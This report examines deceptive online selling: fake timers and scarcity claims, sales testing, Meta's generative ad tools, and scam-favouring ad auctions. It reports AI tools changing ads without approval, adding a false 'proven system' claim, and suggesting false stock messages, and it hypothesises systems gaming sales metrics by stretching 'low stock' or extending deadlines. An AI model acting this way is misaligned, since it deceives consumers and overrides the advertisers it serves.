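Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 11.1% of the sites, but confirmed false timers on only 140, or 1.2%. Official checks in Europe found much higher rates. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports that 42 of 399 online shops (10.5%) used fake countdown timers. The Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) covers 314 traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. Of these, 18% used pressure selling, such as timers or claims that a product was running out. More than half of those cases were misleading, which works out to at least 9% of all the traders.

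These figures don't show a trend. The 2026 check was done during a season full of short sales, and it counted fake scarcity as well as fake timers. Mathur and colleagues' figure is low partly because their software read only text and covered only a few products per shop. If the European authorities concentrated on shops they already suspected, their rates would overstate how common the problem is among shops in general.

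Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns more often on popular sites, so counting the shops that use false scarcity and countdown timers probably understates how often shoppers see them. In November 2025, the CMA began investigating whether time-limited sales at two large retailers, Wayfair and Appliances Direct, ended at the advertised time. The Appliances Direct investigation also covered optional charges. Both companies had received fines by late October 2026, according to Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026).

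### Ads made to look like news

Deceptive design can start before the customer reaches a shop, with an advertorial, which is an ad written to look like an article. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) searched for advertorials linked from ads on 450 news sites, which they visited from two EU countries and the United States between October 2024 and February 2025. From each location, slightly more than a third of the sites they could visit carried at least one ad leading to what they call a problematic advertorial. Almost half of these advertorials promoted health products.

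They measured dark patterns in how an advertorial discloses that it is an ad, not dark patterns that create urgency. The full disclaimer, which explains that the page is an ad and that its owner profits from sales, typically came 96% of the way down the page. About 42% of disclaimers had less contrast with the background than accessibility guidelines require. Short labels such as "Advertorial" usually appeared at the top, which gave some readers an earlier warning. Most labels and disclaimers used smaller type than the rest of the page.

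Papadogiannakis and colleagues counted a page only if it resembled an advertorial and security services considered its domain suspicious. In a manual check, every page they flagged was a problematic advertorial, but they found only 60% of the problematic advertorials in the sample. Because they required a suspicious domain, their results mostly describe dubious operators and are much less informative about advertorials from ordinary companies. Some of the pages had invented authors and identical customer comments, which suggests dishonest sellers rather than content selected for its results.

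Testing could also make an honest seller's page misleading. If readers who notice the disclaimer are less likely to buy, a version that puts it further down the page will sell more, even though the wording is the same.

### Whether the messages raise sales

Scarcity and urgency messages seem to raise sales slightly on average. In 2017, Browne and Jones combined about 6,700 online retail experiments from Qubit, a company that sells marketing tools for websites. Scarcity messages raised revenue per visit by an average of 2.9%, according to Digital Commerce 360. The average increase was 2.3% for social proof (showing what other customers are doing) and 1.5% for urgency (setting a deadline).

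Qubit had a commercial interest in these results, since Mathur and colleagues list it among the suppliers of such messages. The averages also don't separate true messages from false ones, so they can't show directly that a false stock count sells as well as a true one. The immediate effect is probably similar when shoppers can't check.

Effects this small are hard for a single shop to detect. If 3% of visitors buy something, a shop would need about 600,000 visitors for each version of the page to reliably detect a 2.9% increase in purchases from a scarcity message, and about 2.3 million to detect a 1.5% increase from an urgency message. But a system that keeps whichever version is ahead, even without a reliable result, would keep the scarcity message about 79% of the time and the urgency message about 66% of the time with only 50,000 visitors per version. Over many tests and many shops, these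 messages would become more common even if no shop got a statistically significant result.

*Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* combines earlier results with new experiments and suggests that time-limited offers may not increase interest online as they do in physical shops. Online shoppers may be quicker to recognize such offers as a sales tactic. This could still be consistent with Qubit's 1.5%, because an average that small could include many shops where deadlines did nothing or even put customers off.

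Short tests can make a timer look more effective than it is. Richards (2026), the High Court judge in *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors*, found that many of Emma's potential customers could put off buying a mattress, and that Emma used urgency messages to give them a reason not to wait. If a timer only makes people buy sooner, the shop gains much less than the test suggests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 visitors would normally buy this week and another 10 next month. If a timer changes this to 25 this week and 5 next month, a one-week test shows a 25% increase, but the shop still makes only 30 sales in total.

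Emma also gave customers 200 nights to try a mattress and get their money back, so a one-week test could miss most returns.

The judgment also contains a much larger figure. Emma estimated that its net revenue for the quarter fell by 40–60% after it changed its pricing and promotions in January 2025 because of the CMA's investigation. This is weak evidence about timers because the changes concerned how Emma advertised discounts. Richards also treated the link as a correlation because neither side had provided the evidence needed to establish the cause.

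### What a sales test would keep

If customers can't tell a false low-stock message from a true one, the false one has an advantage in a sales test, because the shop can show it all the time. Suppose 5% of a shop's products really are low on stock, and saying so raises revenue from those products by 2.9%. If all products bring in equal revenue, total revenue rises by only about 0.15%. Showing the message on every product would raise it by 2.9%, 20 times as much, if the effect stayed the same.

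A system that could choose when to display "low stock" would therefore be rewarded for repeatedly raising the stock level that counts as low. The phrase might mean 3 items at first, then 20, then 200, without anyone writing a new claim. Such a system could also arrive at a setting like Emma's, which triggers a high-demand message after two visits. The effect would probably weaken as shoppers saw the message everywhere, but the system would keep showing it more often until doing so no longer increased sales, which could be long after the message had stopped being true.

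Timers could become false in a similar way. A shop might start a three-day sale with an accurate timer, and software might then extend the sale because it was going well. If this happened often, the deadlines would be meaningless, even though each was genuine when set. The Australian retailer James Lane planned its extension in advance, according to Rijo, but software rewarded for sales could produce the same result without a plan.

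Automated systems can also easily get false messages to test. ChatGPT, for example, suggested "Only a few left!" for a fictitious shoe shop with no stock. Limiting the system to numbers from the shop's records would reduce the problem, but an accurate number can still appear in a misleading message, as Emma's view count did.

The real cases described here seem to result mainly from people's decisions. In March 2022, after Britain's advertising regulator ruled against some of Emma's discount claims, an employee wrote that the company was "testing different alternatives" and would "continue finding the most aggressive solutions". Richards didn't take this as proof of an intention to deceive, because the message could also mean that the company would go as far as the law allowed. Software that tests ads against a list of forbidden phrases would similarly keep any wording that sold well and wasn't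 on the list.

Shops can also get false messages from other companies. Mathur and colleagues found 22 outside suppliers of activity notices on 1,066 of the shopping sites. One supplier, Woocommerce Notification, advertised that its plugin would "create fake orders of the selected products". Eight of the 17 false stock counts also came from outside code, including popular plugins for the e-commerce platform Shopify.

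A shop owner might install a plugin, see sales rise, and keep it without knowing that it invents the numbers it displays. The owner would then be choosing a false message because it increases sales, without intending to deceive anyone, although the plugin's developer may have known what the code did. With automated testing, the owner would not even need to decide to keep the plugin.

A sales test doesn't account for the threat of a fine. The CMA opened its investigation of Emma in November 2022 and reached the settlement on timers in May 2026. It can now act faster, because since April 2025 it can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. According to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), the CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines across all its consumer cases between April and October 2026. A fine on that scale could easily cost a shop more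 than it gained from a false timer, but a system comparing this week's sales would still keep the timer.

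## Errors and unapproved changes made by commercial ad tools

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram have found changes in their ads that they never requested, made by features that Meta itself had switched on. Of the 11 cases described here, eight look like ordinary generation errors, and three are unapproved changes with no reported falsehood. None provides good evidence that a false version ran because it had earned more clicks or sales.

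### A genuine discount in the wrong ad

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, describes how Meta's tools took discounts from a shop's website and put them in its Facebook and Instagram ads. The shop had turned promotions off in an earlier ad, but the setting didn't carry over when it copied that ad. Bram Van der Hallen, a digital marketing adviser, discovered the problem and posted about it on LinkedIn. He wrote that Meta "may" show the offers when a separate setting is on in Commerce Manager, the software shops use to manage their product listings. Hutchinson doesn't name a shop or say how many ads were affected.

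The shop was already offering the discounts that Meta's tools advertised on its own site, but it had chosen to leave them out of the original ad and may have had a good reason. If a $40 product brings in $10 of profit, a 20% discount takes away $8 of it, so the shop would have to sell five times as many to earn the same amount. A system that counts purchases but not profit would not account for that loss when adding a discount to an ad.

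A genuine discount can also mislead customers in a new context. A "20% off" offer from a page of winter coats may be false in an ad for a summer dress, or the sale may have ended by the time someone sees the ad. Van der Hallen didn't report either problem.

Other advertisers have found that their choices don't carry over when they copy an ad. Meghan Kelly, who runs the agency Formada Social, wrote that when her staff duplicate approved ads, "AI features re-enable themselves" and generate new visuals, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) cites an agency executive who said Meta also sometimes applied new AI features to ads that had launched before those features existed.

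### Links, translations and illustrations

In October 2026, Adweek reported that the agency Exverus had withdrawn live ads to remove changes made by Meta's tools. The tools had added links, translated the text, and generated new images and carousels (sets of images to swipe through) from brands' photos. According to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026), nobody had enabled these features in some of the campaigns.

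Exverus complained about unwanted changes, not false claims, but translation can easily introduce a false claim into an ad. If "water-resistant" becomes "waterproof" in Spanish, an agency whose staff read only English is unlikely to notice.

The online bookseller Bookshop.org found that Meta had added an AI-generated illustration to one of its human-designed ads. An account update had opted the company into the feature that made the change. Bookshop.org wrote that Meta had "enhanced" the ad, "or ruined, really", and it turned off all of Meta's AI ad features.

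### Altered people and products

The British tights brand Snag doesn't use generative AI in its ads and is known for showing models of many sizes. In early 2026, its customers began complaining about ads that looked artificial. Meta had generated new versions from Snag's photos, according to *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026). One showed a woman with three legs, and others made larger models thinner or replaced Black models with white women.

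The thinner bodies are more likely to mislead customers than the extra leg, which is obviously absurd, because a customer may use the photo to judge how the tights fit someone her size. Snag's chief executive, Brie Read, told Marketing Brew that if a picture doesn't show anything real, "you're effectively scamming the customer".

The game publisher Finji made a similar complaint about TikTok, saying that it had run AI-generated ads without Finji's approval and that the ads depicted a Black character from a forthcoming game in a racist and sexualized way.

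Business Insider collected several more cases from Meta's advertisers. The table draws on accounts of Business Insider's reporting in The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026) and EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers*. The patio case comes from Marketing Brew.

| Advertiser | What it supplied | What Meta's tool produced | Whether it ran | Who noticed |
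|---|---|---|---|---|
| REI, an outdoor retailer | An Instagram ad | A bicycle with two handlebars | Yes | The public |
| True Classic, a clothing brand | A photo of a young man in a fleece set | A smiling grandmother in an armchair | Yes, for several days | Customers |
| Abigail Hogue, a marketer | A Valentine's campaign she had shot herself | Garbled text and warped products | Yes | Friends, who accused her of posting "AI slop" |
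| An outdoor patio company | A photo of a patio | Grass growing on top of the patio | Unclear | Its marketing agency |
| A pyjama brand | A pyjama dress | A shirt and trousers | No, only suggested | Its ads consultant |
| A women-only networking group | Its campaign | Ads featuring men | No, only suggested | The same consultant |

If the pyjama image had run, it would have been the clearest case of deception, because customers would have ordered a shirt and trousers and received a dress. The consultant saw it as a suggestion and could reject it before it ran. In the cases that did run, the advertiser often learned of the error from someone who had seen the ad.

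None of these cases involves an invented price or endorsement. Ten of the 11 come from Meta's tools, but this doesn't show that its competitors' tools are more accurate. Google's Performance Max, an automated ad format, also crops and rewrites ads. Brands told Business Insider that the format had largely avoided Meta's worst failures, which is weak evidence in Google's favour. The cases provide no evidence about Amazon's tools.

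### Which of the four sources explains them

| Source of the problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Selection by results | None shown, though Snag's altered ads may have been part of a test |
| Generation errors | 8: Snag, Finji and the six in the previous table |
| Instructions to sell | None shown |
| Dishonest sellers | None |
| Unapproved change, nothing false reported | 3: the website discounts, Exverus and Bookshop.org |

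The eight generation errors all contradicted something the advertiser had supplied or approved, and most would probably have put customers off. The public accounts don't include the instructions that the tools gave their models, so instructions to sell could have contributed to some of the errors. The last three cases don't fit any of the four sources, because those explain how false claims get into ads, and these advertisers objected mainly to losing control of what their ads contained.

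Snag's case comes closest to a tool choosing an ad because it performed well. A Meta spokesperson told Marketing Brew that the company tests AI-made ads on "a small share of ad impressions" to help improve performance. Read put the share at 5% of an advertiser's ads, and Snag said that some of its budget had paid for such tests. If the image of the three-legged woman was one of the test versions, it shows only that the tool generates bad images, not that the tool chose this one for its results.

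The changes to models' bodies and race are harder to interpret. Random errors would make some models larger and others smaller, but Read described changes from larger to thinner and from Black to white. Training on clicks could produce this shift if thin white models had earned more clicks in the past. So could an image model trained mostly on photos of thin white models, even without click data. A before-and-after test on Snag's photos could distinguish the two explanations.

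True Classic's case seems to be evidence against selection, because Meta replaced the brand's top-performing ad, and selection based on past results would have favoured keeping it. Meta's software may have predicted that the grandmother would do better, or it may have been testing something new.

There is better evidence that Meta uses results to decide which features to add to ads. Meta announced that on October 28 it would turn on product browsing in ads that were already running, unless advertisers opted out. Tapping an ad might then open product pages inside the app. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* that Meta cited its own test of 117,700 advertisers, in which the feature produced 3% more conversions.

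Product browsing changes what happens after a tap, and nobody has reported that it misleads customers. But a feature that raised conversions by making products look better than they are would pass the same kind of test. For example, a generated background that makes a small tent look roomy might pass easily, and Meta could then turn it on for every advertiser that hadn't opted out.

Advertisers usually can't check for errors or unapproved changes themselves. In November, the agency Brainlabs warned that Meta's AI could improve an ad's results while the lessons stay inside Meta's systems (Rijo, 2026, *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*). A brand might see sales rise without knowing which generated version was responsible or whether that version was accurate.

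### Why the cases can't give a rate

More than 8 million advertisers use Meta's generative tools, so 11 cases could be a tiny fraction of the errors or a large share of the serious ones. Reporters also look for people with complaints. All eight of the advertisers and agency executives who spoke to Business Insider said that dealing with problems caused by Meta's AI had become routine. But an executive at Iced Media, an agency whose clients include Maybelline, told Parisi in February that she hadn't seen other AI-generated ads go out without the advertiser's consent. Iced is an official partner of Meta and TikTok, which may make it less inclined to criticize them, but its experience suggests that these failures may be uncommon.

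The cases are also a biased sample of errors. People take screenshots of a woman with three legs, but they have no reason to report a believable false claim about a watch case. Selecting ads by their results would favour errors that customers believe, and those are less likely to appear in complaints. Finding few signs of such selection in these cases is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

Scanning ads from outside doesn't depend on complaints, but it has its own problems. In September 2026, Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting generated media, collected 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads. Its software flagged 3,379 of them (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated, and the ad text mentioned AI for only two of the flagged files (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

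The 8.9% is an estimate of how common AI-made media are, not how often they are wrong or who made them. The flagged files could come from a brand, an outside advertiser, a scam page or Meta's own tools. Some were made to look like customers' selfie videos, which could amount to invented endorsements, but nothing links these videos to a platform's tool. Resemble AI checked 971 files for provenance data, an embedded record of how a file was made, and found none.

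Withdrawn ads are even harder to study because Meta removes US commercial ads from its public Ad Library once they stop running. An advertiser that quickly takes down a bad ad therefore also removes it from the public record. Estimating how often ad tools make errors or unapproved changes would require a random sample of ads as advertisers approved them and as they ran, which Meta has, and accurate information about the products, which the advertisers have.

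### Who is responsible under Meta's terms

Meta's contracts put much of the risk on advertisers. Its March 2024 commercial terms required businesses to guarantee that their use of Meta's products "complies with all applicable laws, rules, and regulations" (ConductAtlas, *Commercial use law compliance warranty*, 2026). Advertisers also had to indemnify Meta against third-party claims, for example by covering its costs if a customer sued it over an ad. Meta capped its own liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the advertiser had paid over the previous 12 months.

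*Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), citing Adweek, reports that Meta announced revised terms in October 2026. A new section, "AI Features", makes advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever those features create or change, including features that Meta turns on itself. It also warns that AI features "may make mistakes" and assigns "any and all risks" to the advertiser. Adweek quoted earlier wording on AI-made content, under which an advertiser could "choose to use" Meta's creative tools and was responsible for what it did with the results, which might be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading, offensive, and/or inappropriate".

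A business that rejects the new terms has to stop using Meta's products commercially. *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on October 23 Meta postponed the terms' start date from October 30 to November 20, after publishers and advertisers complained to competition authorities in the EU and Britain. The complaints concerned another new clause, which allows Meta's software to read websites associated with a business's products.

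*Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the preview of that clause in full. It lets Meta "periodically pull updates" from the sites. Meta says the change is about reading product details from shopping sites. More frequent updates could make ads more accurate, for example by removing a discount soon after it ends. They would also give Meta's tools more material to put into ads without asking the shop, which would be responsible for the result under the AI Features section.

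These terms divide responsibility between Meta and the advertiser, but the FTC's test for deception still applies no matter whose software wrote the ad. A shop fined because of Meta's tool may have little chance of recovering the money from Meta. If it had spent $5,000 on ads over the previous year, the cap would limit its claim to $5,000.

Making advertisers responsible gives them a reason to check their ads, and a Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that reviewing what the AI produces is the advertiser's job. This is reasonable when the tool only suggests an image, as with the pyjamas. It is much less reasonable when a change appears after approval or a setting turns itself back on, because the advertiser doesn't know there is anything to review. Meta is better placed to prevent those errors but bears few of the consequences under the terms.

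Complaints can still lead Meta to act. After Read posted about Snag's ads, Meta told her that it had turned the feature off for all advertisers, according to Parisi. But in April, its spokesperson was still describing AI tests that advertisers could opt out of. Hogue asked for a refund for her Valentine's ads and was still waiting weeks later. Snag began looking for other places to advertise, but most advertisers kept buying. In October, Meta reported that its quarterly advertising revenue had grown by 26%.

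## Why ad auctions can favour deceptive sellers

An ad reaches people only if it wins an auction, and winning depends on how much the seller bids and how well the ad performs. Dishonest sellers can often bid more, because a product that costs almost nothing to supply leaves a larger profit on each sale. A platform could therefore show many deceptive ads even if its ad-writing software never produced a false claim.

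### How an auction scores ads

Instagram gives every ad competing for a slot a "total value score" and shows the one with the highest. Its help page names three main factors. They are the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (the predicted chance that this viewer will do what the advertiser wants) and the quality of the ad. The page doesn't explain how Instagram combines them, but a simple version would be:

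score = bid × estimated action rate + quality adjustment

Multiplying the bid by the action rate converts an offer per sale into an offer per showing. A seller who bids $20 per sale, and whose ad has a 0.1% chance of producing a sale each time it is shown, is offering 2 cents per showing. For search ads, Google's *The ad auction* lists similar factors, including the bid, the quality of the ad and website, and the context of the search.

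Suppose an honest seller and a scam compete for the same slot.

| | Honest seller | Scam |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | 2% | 3% |
| Share of clickers who buy | 5% | 4% |
| Buyers per 10,000 showings | 10 | 12 |
| Profit per sale, before ad costs | $20 | $50 |
| Most the seller can pay per showing | 2 cents | 6 cents |

The scammer can pay three times as much as the honest seller, mainly because each sale brings in 2.5 times the profit. The scam ad attracts only 1.2 times as many buyers. Even if it attracted 5 buyers per 10,000 showings, half as many as the honest ad, the scammer could still pay 2.5 cents and win. An auction can therefore favour a deceptive ad that would lose an A/B test on number of sales.

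### How large a quality penalty must be

The honest seller ranks ahead only if the quality adjustment lowers the scam's score by more than 4 cents per showing ($40 per 1,000). If the platform instead multiplies scores by a quality factor, the scam's factor has to be less than a third of the honest seller's.

A smaller penalty can make the platform money without protecting the viewer. In a second-price auction, a common design, the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up. Without a penalty, the scammer pays 2 cents. A 3-cent penalty lowers the scammer's score from 6 cents to 3, so the scammer still wins but pays 5 cents, and the platform earns 3 cents more. Once the penalty exceeds 4 cents, the honest seller wins and pays at most 2 cents. The 3-cent penalty would still protect viewers in any auction where an honest seller could pay 4 cents, because the scammer would lose.

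A platform can set the penalty by charging each ad for the harm it does. *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions* (2014) works through an example in which this raises the platform's total revenue by about 14%, because people who see fewer annoying ads keep coming back. But the charge covers only what the publisher loses when people view fewer pages. People may leave at once if an ad annoys them, but a person who loses their savings weeks after seeing an ad may never connect the loss with the platform. A charge based on lost views would therefore be much too small for a convincing scam.

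Instagram's quality score has a similar weakness. It uses feedback, such as how often people hide the ad, and signs of low quality, such as sensationalized language. A deceptive ad could do well on both if it is believable and calmly worded.

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a random sample of advertisers after their ads have run and fining them according to the harm done. Sellers who expect to do a lot of harm would then stay out of the auction. In the example, a scam that buys 100,000 showings at 2 cents each makes $4,000 after paying for them. If the platform audits one campaign in 100, the fine has to be more than $400,000 to make the scam unprofitable. Few scammers would pay such a fine if they could abandon a fake account instead, so audits would probably work only if the platform knew who its advertisers were or held a deposit from them.

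### Adverse selection

Adverse selection is a market outcome in which the worse sellers are most willing to pay to take part. The idea comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000. Buyers can't tell which is which, so they will offer about $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they will keep them, and only the lemons will be left for sale.

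In an ad auction, honest sellers leave because dishonest ones push up the price of being seen. The honest seller in the example would have to pay more than 6 cents per showing to outbid the scam, and would lose over 4 cents each time. However, an honest seller whose customers come back may be able to afford higher bids.

### Evidence from search ads and trust seals

The best-known early evidence comes from *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2006). Edelman collected ads and unpaid results for 1,397 popular search terms in January 2006. He judged the websites behind them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for junk mail, harmful downloads, scams and other problems. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

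| Search engine | Untrustworthy sites among the top 50 unpaid results | Untrustworthy sites among the top 50 ads |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Yahoo | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| MSN | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| AOL | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| Ask | 3.1% | 8.2% |

Search engines rank unpaid results partly by how many other sites link to them, which helps keep bad sites out. That could explain the gap without any adverse selection among advertisers. But the advertised sites were also untrustworthy more often than popular websites in general, where the rate was about 2.5%. Part of the remaining difference may come from the kinds of site that advertise, because a shop with sign-up forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a simple information page can.

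Edelman found a similar pattern among sites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A seal is most useful to a site that visitors don't already trust, so an obscure shop has more reason to get one than eBay does. TRUSTe also relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more closely, had only 3 untrustworthy sites among 287, although the low rate could be luck with so few sites.

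TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, describing its process as rigorous and saying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn certification. SiteAdvisor tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. The result is therefore better evidence that the seal attracted sites people would want to avoid than that TRUSTe failed to apply its own rules.

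The auction's scoring rule also seems to matter. Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan, in *Quality Uncertainty and the Performance of Online Sponsored Search Markets*, compared Yahoo, which at the time ranked ads by bid alone, with Google, which also counted their click-through rate. They used 36 search terms, divided equally among products whose quality buyers can judge before paying (such as books), only afterwards (cruises) or possibly never (tax services). The published version reports adverse selection for hard-to-judge products in Yahoo's auction, but no evidence of it in Google's.

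Edelman's figures fit this result. On Google, 4.4% of the top-ranked ads led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 5.9% of all the ads he collected there. On Yahoo, 6.4% of the top-ranked ads did, compared with 5.4% of the rest. But counting clicks helps only if people avoid bad sellers' ads. In the example above, the scam gets more clicks than the honest seller, so rewarding clicks would help the scam.

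*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (2022), by Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, compared products from ads targeted using people's online behaviour with alternatives, including similar products found by searching. One of its studies covered 493 participants and 2,370 products. According to Li Jiang's *Discussion “Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare”*, vendors with an F rating were significantly more common among the ads than among the search results, and the advertised products cost 25% more on average. The higher prices alone don't show dishonesty, because any seller who pays for ads has to recover the cost, so the ratings are better evidence of adverse selection.

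### What Meta's internal documents describe

Internal Meta documents give a more detailed picture of a modern ad auction. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories that began revealing them in November 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That figure includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it isn't an estimate of deceptive ads alone. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, according to another document. Meta estimated that it showed 15 billion of those ads a day.

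Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give the corrected figure. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the software estimated a 90% chance for each of 100 advertisers, and those estimates were accurate, about 90 scammers would avoid a ban. Banning all 100 would also remove about 10 honest businesses, which is the argument for a high threshold.

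Suspected scammers below the threshold had to pay more to win auctions. Meta called these surcharges "penalty bids", and they worked much like the quality penalty in the example. According to Reuters, Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one it sold, offsetting some of the lost revenue. Stone said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the penalty was large enough to keep some scams from winning.

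Meta found in 2024 that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It began charging the company more but kept running its ads. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them, because Meta's software tries to match ads to each person's interests. This follows from the scoring. Suppose someone's earlier clicks make them twice as likely as other people to buy from the scam in the example. The scam can now pay 12 cents to reach that person, so a penalty large enough for everyone else no longer works, and it would have to exceed 10 cents to do so.

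Meta also had a financial reason to limit enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

The number of deceptive ads in an auction depends heavily on whom the platform lets bid. In 2024, about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated enforcement team cut this share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and the share was back to about 16% by mid-2025.

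### Official action on scam ads

After the first story, two US senators urged regulators to investigate, and in December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it profited from scams. Meta strongly disagreed with the allegations.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission took the most important step so far in an investigation it had begun in April 2024. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta didn't properly assess this risk or take effective measures against it, such as detecting fake accounts that posted scam ads in large numbers, often automatically. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) says the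 consumer organisation had supplied evidence and asked the Commission to speed up its investigation.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to the Associated Press, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). It can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission could then fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. One of the documents seen by Reuters had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, far less than the $7 billion a year from the riskiest ads. A fine near the maximum would exceed a year's revenue from those ads.

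The Commission suggests several remedies, including verifying advertisers' identities, making it easier to report scams and exchanging warnings with banks. Before Taiwan required verification, unverified advertisers there produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, according to one of Meta's analyses. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it.

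But many scammers had also targeted other countries, and Meta's software responded to the block by showing their ads more often there. Verification in the EU could likewise push some scam ads into other markets. It also doesn't stop a verified business from making false claims, and none of the Commission's listed suggestions addresses how the auction scores ads.

### The same ad writer with worse sellers

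An ad-writing tool can seem to have become less honest when only the mix of sellers has changed. Suppose the tool writes misleading ads 2% of the time for honest sellers and 60% of the time for dishonest sellers, because of what the dishonest sellers ask for. If dishonest sellers get 5% of impressions, 4.9% of all impressions will be misleading. If they outbid other sellers and get 15%, the figure rises to 10.7%. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that training the tool on clicks had made it less honest.

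Horwitz saw how such a tool can help a bad seller when he tested Meta's defences for Reuters. He created ads that asked people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ software suggested 10 variants, one of which included the text "Break the cycle and start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system."

No proven system existed, so the tool had added a false claim to an ad already meant to test Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes. Meta suggested that Horwitz approve all the variants, after which its software would spend more on those that performed best. He declined, so it is unknown which one would have performed best. The test still shows how a dishonest brief, an error by the tool and selection by performance could combine in a single ad.

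### Whether winning scams could teach the ad writer

Deceptive sellers might also affect the ads a tool writes for honest ones. If a platform trains its tool on ads that did well, and scams win many auctions, the tool could learn phrases such as "proven system" from scams and suggest them to a bookstore or a gym. This is a hypothesis, and neither the Meta documents that Reuters described nor the published trials of ad-writing tools trained on clicks provide evidence that it has happened.

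Auctions that favour deceptive sellers could plausibly put more deceptive ads into a model's training data, because an ad has to win auctions to be included. For example, a scam with a large budget could easily have reached the 2,000 impressions needed to enter AdLlama's training data. But that data compared versions of the same ad, so a scam's wording would have looked better only if it earned more clicks, however high the scam's profit margin. Some scam tactics, such as fake celebrity endorsements, might not transfer to an ordinary shop's ads.

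A platform could test whether the style of scam ads spreads to honest sellers' ads by training two copies of the same model, one on all the platform's past ads and the other without ads from sellers it later banned for fraud. Both copies would get the same amount of training data and then write ads for the same honest businesses. If the copy trained on all the ads made more unsupported claims, the style would have spread.

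## Whether repeat business makes deception unprofitable

Scam sellers can bid high for ads partly because they don't expect to see their customers again. An ordinary shop usually hopes for a second sale, and a customer who feels cheated may not come back. Economists have long argued that this risk can be enough to keep a seller honest. If so, false claims would be much less useful in a system that optimized ads for a seller's true long-run profit than in one that optimized for clicks.

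### The break-even point

Suppose a shop earns $20 on a customer's first purchase and another $60 on later ones. A customer won honestly is worth $80. A customer won with a false claim, who discovers the truth and never returns, is worth $20. The false claim therefore has to bring in more than four times as many customers, an increase of over 300%, before it pays. If the shop sells something people rarely buy twice, and expects only $2 from later purchases, an increase of just over 10% is enough. In general:

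break-even increase in sales = future profit lost per customer ÷ profit on the first sale

Hardly any change of wording could quadruple a shop's sales, but a 10% increase is plausible.

This rule assumes that every deceived customer finds out. If only one in ten does, the average deceived customer of the first shop is worth $74, and the false claim becomes profitable once it raises sales by about 8%. So a shop with very loyal customers can still profit from deceiving them, as long as few notice.

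### The case for reputation

The economist Phillip Nelson made an influential version of the optimistic argument in 1974, about products that people can judge only by using them. An ad for such a product reminds people of the brand, which helps a seller more if its customers liked the product. Sellers of good products therefore gain the most from advertising, so people who respond to ads without much thought will still tend to end up with good products.

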